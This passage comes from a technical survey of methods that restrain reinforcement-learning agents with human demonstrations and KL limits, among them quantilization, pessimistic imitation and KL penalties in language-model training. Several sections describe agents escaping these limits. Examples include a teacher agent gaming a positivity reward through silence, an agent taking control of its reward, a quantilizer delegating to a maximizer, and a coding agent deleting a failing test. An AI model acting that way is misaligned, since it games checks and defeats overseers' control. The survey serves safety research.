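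The rule for replacing demonstrations introduces another proxy. Gong and colleagues reached their 54 percent success rate by preferring shorter flights, but the agent's own flights then became much rougher. Their average roughness was 40.9, compared with 11.0 in the first round, although individual flights varied widely. Preferring smooth flights instead lowered the average to 12.7, but the success rate was only 42 percent. In the hospital, a preference for short trips would replace the porter's recordings with the robot's own trips through the fire door.

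In *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2023), Yang, Yu and colleagues update the reference continuously. Their method, HYPO, trains a second policy, the guider, which imitates the demonstrations at first and gradually shifts toward imitating the agent. This shift is controlled by a classifier that learns to distinguish the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's. A KL penalty discourages the agent from departing from the guider, and this penalty shrinks over time. On four sparse-reward tasks with simulated robots, HYPO clearly outperformed POfD and LOGO, another method that relies on a fixed, flawed expert.

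The proof that the guider helps early in training assumes that the demonstrator's actions are better than the agent's in every state. That's plausible in states near the recorded ones, but a few flawed demonstrations give little evidence about other states. Later in training, the guider imitates the agent, so staying close to the guider no longer means staying close to human behavior.

### Learning when to hand over control

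All these methods reduce the demonstrator's influence over time, but somebody has to choose how fast. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the expert's influence based on the agent's results. Their expert is a program that can choose an action in any state, not a set of recordings. The method divides training into blocks of 100 steps and randomly assigns each block to the expert or the learner. The expert's share of the blocks rises if its blocks earn clearly more reward than the learner's and falls otherwise.

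If the expert only had to match the learner, instead of clearly exceeding it, it could keep its share indefinitely, so Affinita and colleagues apply a small penalty for using it. Without the penalty, the method never fully stopped using the expert on 13 of 25 control tasks, even after the learner had caught up, and this capped performance at the expert's level. With the penalty, the method reached a set level of performance a median of 2.55 times faster on these tasks than the same algorithm without an expert. No fixed schedule they tried worked well on every task.

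They also tested an expert that always fails. In a simulated crossing of a frozen lake, a third of the squares are holes that end the run, and the only reward is for reaching the far side. The expert plans the shortest route but ignores the slippery ice, so it never arrives. The learner kept the general route, learned to avoid the holes, and succeeded in 98.5 percent of test runs. The next-best guided method tested succeeded in 28 percent, and an agent without an expert never left the start.

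Guidance worked here even though the expert's route was dangerous, because the agent lost its reward if it fell into a hole. The hospital's proxy reward has no such penalty for using the fire door. A porter who avoids the door gets less reward than a robot that uses it, so the method would treat the porter's caution as a weakness and stop using the porter as a guide sooner.

### Demonstrations that set only the noise

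Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, remove demonstrations from the agent's objective altogether. In their method, Data-Guided Noise, reward alone trains the agent's average action in each state, μ(s). Demonstrations determine how the agent varies its actions around that average while exploring. The agent draws each action from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), which describes the size and direction of the noise. Training chooses Σ to minimize

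−Σ_demonstrations log N(a; μ(s), Σ(s))

where the sum covers every recorded state s and action a, and N is the density of the bell curve. In effect, the noise has to be large enough, and in the right direction, to make the recorded actions likely.

Suppose the robot drives straight ahead at a spot where the porter steered 20 degrees left. With one steering angle to choose, the loss is smallest when the variance of the noise equals the average squared difference between the recorded actions and the robot's own. The standard deviation is therefore 20 degrees, and the robot soon tries the porter's turn. If the turn leads to reward, μ moves toward it, and both the difference and the noise shrink.

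The noise is symmetric, though, so the robot tries turning 20 degrees to the right just as often. That could be dangerous if the porter was steering away from the stairs. Dong and colleagues also tried a version that shifts the average of the exploratory actions toward the recorded ones, which would reduce this problem. It performed about as well as the symmetric version on the robot-arm tasks where they compared the two.

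The difference can also stay large because the robot has found a better action than the porter's. The noise would then keep disturbing good behavior, so Dong and colleagues phase it out. On some tasks they multiply it by exp(−t/30,000) after t steps, which leaves 37 percent of it after 30,000 steps and 5 percent after 90,000. On the others they switch it off once the agent succeeds in half of its last ten training runs.

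They tested Data-Guided Noise on seven simulated tasks that give a reward only for success. In three, a robot hand spins a pen, opens a door or moves a ball. In the other four, a robot arm lifts a cube, moves a can, fits a tool onto a peg or hangs up a tool. The method matched or beat the best competing method on every task, with gains of up to two to three times, although each result averages only three runs. Its advantage was largest on the harder tasks. When moving the ball, it did about twice as well as the algorithm it builds on, which simply adds the demonstrations to the agent's training data.

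Data-Guided Noise also did about as well as a method that lets the agent choose between its own action and one from a cloned policy. That other method did much worse when the clone was poorly trained or when the demonstrators used several different strategies, while Data-Guided Noise was less sensitive to both. To test varied strategies, Dong and colleagues included recordings from inexperienced operators, labeled "worse" in the dataset, but all of these demonstrations were successful. The experiments therefore show that Data-Guided Noise tolerates clumsy demonstrations, but they provide little evidence about failed or harmful ones.

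### A separate veto

The methods so far use demonstrations to decide where to search and rely on reward to correct mistakes. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety check that comes from neither the demonstrations nor the reward. The robot watches one video of a person doing a household task, such as putting food in an oven, and divides the video into segments like "open" and "pick up". It then tries to achieve the result of each segment with its own body.

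The robot samples possible movements from a bell curve centered on the person's movement. Before the robot acts, a set of neural networks estimates how likely each movement is to cause a particular failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a dropped object. A movement's risk is its highest estimate across all the failure types. The robot carries out the movement with the lowest risk, unless every movement's risk is above a threshold. In that case, it reverses its last movement and tries something else, and after 50 unsuccessful tries it goes back and chooses a different grip.

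Bahety and colleagues trained these networks in simulation, where the robot could collide with things without harm. The veto therefore does not depend on whether the person in the video was careful, and there is no reason to weaken it as the robot learns.

The SafeMimic experiments covered seven real tasks, with five attempts at each. The robot never completed a whole task by copying the person's movements directly, partly because a human grip often doesn't suit a robot arm. With SafeMimic, it completed 40 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the task. A human observer judged 14.2 percent of actions unsafe when the robot explored without the veto, and 0.6 percent with it. When the robot copied the person directly, the veto reduced unsafe actions from 13.4 to 0.5 percent.

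A rate of 0.6 percent is still high for a robot that works around people. If errors were independent, a robot taking 100 actions would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one unsafe action. The veto also blocks some safe movements, and reversing a movement can't undo some kinds of damage, such as a glass broken when the robot drops it.

The larger limitation is that engineers have to list the types of failure in advance and simulate situations similar to the real ones. The veto would stop the delivery robot from hitting the trolley, even if the porter had sometimes hit it, but it would stop the robot from opening the fire door only if someone had thought to include fire alarms.

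## What strong optimization does to a limit learned from human behavior

Quantilization caps how much more often an agent takes any action than a person would. Unlike SafeMimic's veto, this cap is meant to limit even harms that nobody has listed. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilization in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

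### Choosing at random from the best actions

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by expected reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to how often the person would take it. With q = 1, it copies the person. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action the person might take, like an agent under a support constraint.

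The porter in the earlier example responds to the trolley in four ways, with proxy rewards of 1 for waiting, 0.5 for the detour, 2 for squeezing past and 3 for the fire door. The top tenth of this behavior by proxy reward consists of every use of the fire door, every squeeze past the trolley and a few of the waits. In the last column of the table, each false alarm is assumed to do the hospital 5 points of harm, which the proxy reward leaves out.

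| Policy | Wait | Detour | Squeeze past | Fire door | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter (q = 1) | 75% | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| q = 0.5 | 90% | 0% | 8% | 2% | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| q = 0.1 | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | −2.00 |

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person:

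new(a) ≤ old(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that an action causes, which can be any number from zero up. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ new(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ old(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human level. If the porter causes an average of 2 dollars of damage per trolley, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 20 dollars on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 200. The engineers don't need to know what c is, because the bound holds for every kind of harm. No other policy under the same cap earns more proxy reward, since the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

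*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, as q decreases, the true value rises until q = 0.1 and has collapsed by q = 0.01, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

Researchers also disagree about whether the restraint would last. A quantilizer might build a second agent that simply maximizes reward. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under the human distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

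### When the proxy misses benefits

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. If the hidden part can only lower the total, then

true performance ≥ the quantilizer's proxy reward − k/q

where k is the average hidden loss in the demonstrations. This is the best guarantee that any strategy can offer in that case. A similar guarantee holds if hidden benefits have a known upper limit.

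Without such a limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the porter uses detours to drop off urgent samples at the laboratory, and the delivery score ignores this. The benefit may offset the harm from the occasional fire alarm, so the porter's average hidden loss looks small. But the detours score lowest, so a 0.5-quantilizer excludes them and doubles the use of the fire door, which makes it less safe than copying the porter.

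Carey trained quantilizers on human recordings of three tasks with misleading rewards. In the first, a car was supposed to cross a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was Video Pinball, where trapping the ball between two bumpers earns points indefinitely. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the misleading reward.

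Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat it on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that even there the guarantee did not strictly apply, because the quantilizers had only a sample of human behavior and could only approximate its top fraction.

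### Many small departures

The cap of 1/q applies to one choice, but a robot makes many. Suppose a corridor has ten trolleys, and squeezing past all ten on one trip wears through the robot's brake cable, while squeezing past nine or fewer does no harm. The original porter, who squeezed past 30 percent of the time and otherwise waited, would squeeze past all ten on about one trip in 169,000.

A robot that applies a 0.3-quantilizer at each trolley squeezes past every time, so it ruins the cable on every trip. Each choice is only 3.3 times as likely as it was for the porter, but over ten choices these factors multiply to 169,000. With q = 0.1, the factor for ten choices would be 10 billion.

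If each squeeze did separate damage, the robot's total would still be at most 3.3 times the porter's. The cap fails only when harm depends on a combination of choices. Engineers can restore the cap by ranking complete trips and picking from the top 30 percent. The robot then ruins the cable on at most one trip in about 51,000. But it squeezes past only 4.7 trolleys per trip on average, compared with 3 for the porter and 10 for the robot that treats each trolley separately. Ranking every possible trip is also much harder than ranking three actions.

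### From fractions to KL budgets

A quantilizer's KL divergence from the person is at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1, because no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Conversely, if the base policy (the policy that a limit refers to) does something with probability p, an agent can do it every time with a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to always do something that the base policy does about once in 22,026 tries. A limit of 20 nats allows it to always do something that the base policy does about once in 485 million tries.

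A KL limit is weaker than a quantilizer's cap in one important way, because it restricts only an average. If a person takes an action once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000 times, but an agent with the matching KL limit of 2.3 nats can take it about 20 percent of the time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using a language model as the base policy. Engineers would prompt it to write as a good person describing how to accomplish a task, then draw many answers and keep the best. Keeping the best of n answers raises the probability of any answer by at most a factor of n, much like a 1/n-quantilizer. The post concludes that this gains little, because it adds power only by making unusual answers more likely. One of those answers may be written as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and capable person.

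It also takes a lot of computation, since matching the once-in-22,026 figure would require 22,026 answers for every question. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, who has written a related proposal, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open question. Another commenter, replying to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that the bigger danger is a base distribution that was unsafe to begin with.

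### What an imitator cannot rule out

Even perfectly safe demonstrators do not guarantee a safe base policy. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) assume that people can be trusted to avoid some bad outcome, and that an agent must stay close to a model trained to imitate them. They ask whether the agent then also stays close to the people themselves.

With ordinary distances it would, by the triangle inequality. If the pharmacy is 10 meters from the lift and the lift is 10 meters from the ward, the pharmacy can't be more than 20 meters from the ward. KL divergence has no such property. Suppose the porter never uses the fire door, but the cloned policy gives it a 1 percent chance and otherwise matches the porter:

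- KL(porter ‖ clone) = ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats, so the clone is very accurate.
- KL(robot ‖ clone) = 0 for a robot that behaves exactly like the clone.
- KL(robot ‖ porter) is infinite, because the robot sometimes does what the porter never does.

Cloning makes the first of these small, the limit controls the second, and safety depends on the third. With a budget of 4.6 nats, the robot can use the fire door every time.

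Better training doesn't fully solve this, because good predictions should be uncertain in situations the training data doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weights them by their initial plausibility and how well they have predicted so far, and averages their predictions. If the lights go out for the first time, the recordings don't show what the porter would do, so the imitator has to give some probability to many actions the porter would never take. Sampling from the imitator will rarely produce these actions, but an optimizer can search for them.

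### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations count for more. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the lights going out. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator.
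2. Write a modified version that makes the same predictions until E occurs, and afterwards predicts actions that earn almost the highest possible reward.
3. The modification adds some number of bits, Δ, so the new program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. Until E occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other.
5. Every program has such a modified version. When E occurs, these versions together hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's belief.

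The imitator therefore gives every sequence of later actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. An agent that switches to this policy when E occurs has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ · ln 2, where Δ = d + K(reward) + K(E) + K(target)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, and d is the length of some fixed code. The theorem states a looser bound than its proof yields. The target term sets the reward to aim for. Its length is the hardest to interpret because it also involves the probability that the imitator gave to everything that happened before. If Δ were 30 bits, the whole switch would use at most 20.8 nats. The agent uses this amount only once, however long it goes on acting.

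The bound does not depend on how safe the demonstrators were, or directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still new, and it helps very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also copy the imitator until something new happens, without using any of the deviation the limit allows, and then use all of it.

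The theorem is a reason to worry about KL limits only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for a very capable agent acting in the real world, which could secure its reward permanently by taking control of how people assign it. The theorem proves that a near-optimal policy exists within the KL budget, but a real training process may not find it. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to run exactly, so the result applies to an idealized predictor that increasingly careful predictors would approach.

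Measuring distance differently can make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into another. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent limited by this distance moves probability only toward actions with the highest expected reward, even if its base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. With a limit of 0.05, the robot would move 5 percentage points of probability from waiting to using the fire door, which the original porter never used. Jing and colleagues' distance has the same weakness, but a finite KL limit around the porter's true policy would rule out the fire door.

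### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a base model from Mistral. One copy of the model played a student, and an agent built on another copy played a teacher. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

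The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is common in language model training. They had trouble finding one strong enough to restrain an agent that had discovered a high-reward strategy but weak enough to let it learn, so they built a network that could not exceed its budget.

The agent, which played the teacher, learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the scoring model gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Rewards add up over the conversation, so many quick silences can score more in total than a few warm replies. The agent used most of its budget on its first few turns, because after both sides had been silent for a while, more silence was already likely under the base model. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing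 to fit in more turns. It could not reliably keep the student silent when the budget was 10 nats.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

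A KL divergence of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, but the agent doesn't have to spread the divergence evenly. Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total limit the same, which halved the average per token. The agent with a 10-nat limit was silent about as often as before, and the agent with a 20-nat limit was silent more often. The researchers therefore recommend that developers measure the total KL divergence over an episode instead of the average per token.

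A cutoff on individual actions might not catch this kind of switch. If the agent spreads 20 nats evenly over ten tokens, each token can still have a probability of about 14 percent under the base model, far above a 2 percent cutoff.

The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a worried student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text. But they are guessing about data they did not examine. Web text contains plenty of blank lines and broken transcripts, and the model may have learned silence from those.

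The experiment confirms only part of the theory. It shows that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple behavior that people would rarely show, for a small one-time penalty. It does not show that high-reward policies are simple because they are optimal, which is a central step in the theorem, since silence is simple for other reasons. No unprecedented event triggered the switch, and the result was a condescending teacher rather than a catastrophe. There were also only three usable agents per budget, since the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned to earn much less reward.

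### When a higher score makes things worse

Cohen and colleagues offer their result as one explanation for over-optimization, in which training on a proxy reward first improves the true outcome and then harms it. They cite work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who trained agents on a simplified copy of a known "real" reward. As the agents moved further from the base policy, the real reward rose and then fell along a roughly quadratic curve.

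*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar fall in performance under reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model trained on people's judgments supplies the reward. An agent with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from its base policy had a win rate of 40.2 percent. Without a KL penalty, the divergence rose to 192.6 nats and the win rate fell to 7.2 percent.

The researchers then retrained the reward model to give pessimistic estimates. With this model, an agent without a KL penalty moved 114 nats from its base policy and had a win rate of 40.8 percent. A large departure therefore doesn't have to be harmful if the reward is accurate or cautious enough. The silent teacher had a budget of only 10 nats, so a small departure isn't necessarily safe either. Nats measure how unusual the agent's behavior is for the base policy, which is only a rough guide to how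 bad the behavior is.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also keeps many hypotheses about the demonstrator, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, instead of averaging their predictions. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

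Suppose three hypotheses about the porter are plausible, with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent:

| Prediction | Wait | Squeeze past | Fire door | Ask the porter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A (50%) | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis B (30%) | 60% | 35% | 5% | |
| Hypothesis C (20%) | 75% | 15% | 10% | |
| Weighted average | 68% | 28.5% | 3.5% | |
| Lowest value | 60% | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Under a KL limit based on the average, a robot with a budget of 3.4 nats can use the fire door every time. No finite budget allows this if the limit is based on the lowest values instead, because hypothesis A gives using the door zero probability.

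If the true description of the porter is one of the plausible hypotheses, the lowest value can never exceed the porter's real probability for an action. It follows that

KL(robot ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(robot ‖ porter)

Any robot within the tolerance of the imitator is therefore also within the tolerance of the porter, so the missing triangle inequality no longer matters. The robot can still use reward to improve on the porter. Always squeezing past the trolley requires a tolerance of 1.9 nats here, compared with 1.2 if hypothesis A is true and the limit refers to the porter directly. With a tolerance below 0.29 nats, the robot cannot act on its own every time, so it must sometimes decline to choose and should ideally ask for help.

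For a given number α, a hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses that are at least as likely, including itself. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, this probability is at least 99 percent.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on its own in a simulated travel agency. Three clients want restaurants chosen at random in particular proportions, for example with a Michelin star two-thirds of the time. They quit once there is strong evidence that the proportions are wrong. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients need a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so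 it asked for help in about 4 percent of those steps. But the simulated world is tiny, and the true demonstrator was always among the hypotheses.

### What the caution costs

The guarantee fails if no hypothesis describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge will often happen in practice. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough but leave the question open. Choosing α is also difficult, because it should be well below w, which nobody knows. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses in the set, so the lowest values shrink, the robot asks more often, and one strange hypothesis can forbid a good action.

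The imitator asks less over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results forever, the expected total is finite. But for three actions and the values of w and α above, their upper bound on that total is about 7 × 10^31, which would allow a robot to ask at every tenth trolley for the whole life of a hospital. The travel agency case suggests that the real number can be far lower. However, the proof covers an imitator that acts alone, and an optimizer may seek out unfamiliar situations where the hypotheses disagree.

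Their guarantee about harmful events is similarly loose. If an event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts. With the same numbers, however, the bound is useful only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about e^(−40 billion), which is effectively zero.

Any limit that prevents radically inhuman behavior may also reduce performance by excluding some of the best solutions. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, makes an informal case for a related agent that is pessimistic about how the world works. An agent with no pessimism should greatly outperform people on most tasks, because people do not act optimally. If performance falls gradually as pessimism increases, a fairly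 pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than its human mentor, though no formal result confirms this.

The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

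### Sampling only where models agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) later used several generative models in a similar way, though without an optimizer. Some of the models may be unsafe, and it isn't known which. A simple mixture of them is vulnerable to a single unsafe model. The paper's algorithm instead either produces an output or abstains, and its risk is competitive with that of the safest models, provided the safe models overlap in what they produce.

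*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) gives a variant that shows the connection to the pessimistic imitator. The algorithm draws an output from the average of all the models and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for this output) / (average of all its probabilities)

where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. With s = 1, the chance of drawing and accepting a given output in one round is exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. If the three hypotheses about the porter were three models with equal weight, the algorithm would draw "squeeze past" 26.7 percent of the time and accept it 56 percent of the time, which gives 15 percent, as in the table. It would never accept the fire door.

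This variant is less strict when the models disagree. If it rejects every draw in a fixed number of rounds, it tosses a coin and either abstains or returns one of the rejected outputs. It can therefore return an output that one model rules out completely, although more rounds make this less likely.

Agreement among the models does not protect against habits they share, such as using the fire door if they all learned from porters who sometimes used it.

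## The base model as a limit in language model training

Reinforcement learning on a language model almost always starts from a base model that already imitates text. The base model supplies the answers that training can reward, and many developers also penalize the new model for moving away from it. The base model therefore acts as a soft limit, much like the porter's policy for the delivery robot, but its demonstrators are all the people who wrote the training text.

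### What the penalty allows

The usual objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives it, is

maximize the average of reward − β · KL(new ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers often use a base model that they have fine-tuned on example answers. The training program estimates the divergence at each token from the probabilities that the two models give it.

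In mathematics and coding, the reward is often verifiable, meaning that a program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the ideal solution for this case. It follows the exponential formula from the robot examples, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities. All correct answers get the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change. As β approaches zero, the solution approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

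This ideal solution can be very different from the reference. At β = 0.04, one of the values in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the factor is about 72 billion. If the reference gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the ideal solution gives one 98.6 percent of the time, so a penalty of this strength rules out almost nothing that the checker rewards.

Real training falls well short of the ideal, because it can only reinforce answers it samples. It also tends to lose variety that the ideal solution would keep. Without a penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. Dymetman argues that a small penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. A real network can't match the filtered model exactly, and as β shrinks, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

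### Recipes that keep, weaken or drop the penalty

Most of the recipes below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a large open model, keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by domain. It reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools, removes the penalty by setting its coefficient, β, to zero. The main experiments in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, do the same.

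Dropping the penalty can make training unstable. In *Target Policy Optimization*, when the only reward came at the end of an answer, GRPO's error rose during training without the penalty. But that penalty was measured against the model that had generated the latest batch of answers, so it kept each update small without tying the model to human text.

Other methods update the reference model during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces it with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such resets work better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakens steadily. Each reset applies the factor exp(reward/β) again, so ten ideal rounds at β end at the same policy as a single round at β/10. The limit therefore loosens as training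 goes on, even though the penalty looks constant, much like the growing tolerance in Jing and colleagues' method.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies a divergence penalty only to tokens that the reward neither encourages nor discourages. It also trains the model to imitate its original answers to general questions. The recipe includes a threshold for divergence, but crossing it doesn't stop training.

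Even the stated β is only a rough guide. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the usual way of estimating the KL divergence in GRPO pushes the model in a slightly wrong direction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for this.

### What support means for text

A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function that never outputs zero. Every string therefore has a nonzero probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, so a strict support constraint would exclude nothing. A usable definition needs a threshold, which engineers can set for each token, for each complete answer, or by what appears in a fixed number of samples.

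*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses something close to a per-token threshold. During training, it generates text with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, and it excludes the same tokens when updating the model. But the current model determines which tokens to exclude, so the allowed region moves with it instead of staying around the base model.

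A probability threshold for whole answers is hard to set because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. One model that Wu and colleagues studied writes 10,422 tokens per answer on average, with an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.44 nats per token. Multiplying the two gives about 4,600 nats, so a typical answer has a probability of roughly 10^−1,990. A ten-token string in which every token has a probability of 1 percent is far more likely, at 10^−20. Any threshold low enough to allow ordinary long answers would therefore allow nearly every short one.

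Counting samples avoids this problem because it includes every sample with a given kind of outcome, such as a correct answer, whatever the exact wording. But it can't measure the probability of outcomes too rare to appear in the samples.

Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. It could repair the program, delete the test, or disable the test with a longer command. The numbers here are invented, and the last column gives the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts produces the outcome.

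| What the agent writes | Least likely token | Probability of this exact text | Outcome appears in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct repair of 500 tokens | 5% | about 10^−96 | almost certain, since 40% of attempts contain some repair |
| A 3-token command that deletes the test | 0.5% | 0.4% | 98% |
| A 20-token command that disables the test | 30% | 3 × 10^−11 | 1 in 29 million |

A cutoff of 1 percent per token excludes only the deletion, but a cutoff of one in a million per answer allows only the deletion. Requiring the outcome to appear in 1,000 attempts excludes only the 20-token command.

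Sampling settings also change the result. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and top-p sampling, which kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95 percent. If the first token of the deletion has a probability of 0.5 percent and one other token has the rest, these settings never produce the deletion. Training that samples from the full distribution could still produce it.

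### Solutions kept, gained and lost

Wu and colleagues first posted their paper in July 2025. In the latest version, they compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of attempts at each question. They count a question as kept if both models solve it at least once, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the earlier model does. The models made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at most mathematics questions and 1,024 or 2,048 at most others. OLMo-2 made 256 attempts per question.

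| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng 7B, questions with images | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

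After training, every model had lost more solvable questions than it had gained, though most could still solve well over 90 percent of those they could solve before. Training mainly made success more reliable. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96 percent of puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for the earlier model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 percent on the first attempt and the earlier model solved 4 percent, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30 percent and the earlier model 40 percent.

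Some of these changes are luck. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has only a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a test of that size. But if two models were equally capable, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

The comparison is also less informative about human text than the term "base model" suggests, because ProRL started from a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

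The KL penalty does not by itself cause the losses. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal penalized solution never lowers the chance of finding a correct answer, for any number of attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame training that continues on questions the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

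1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

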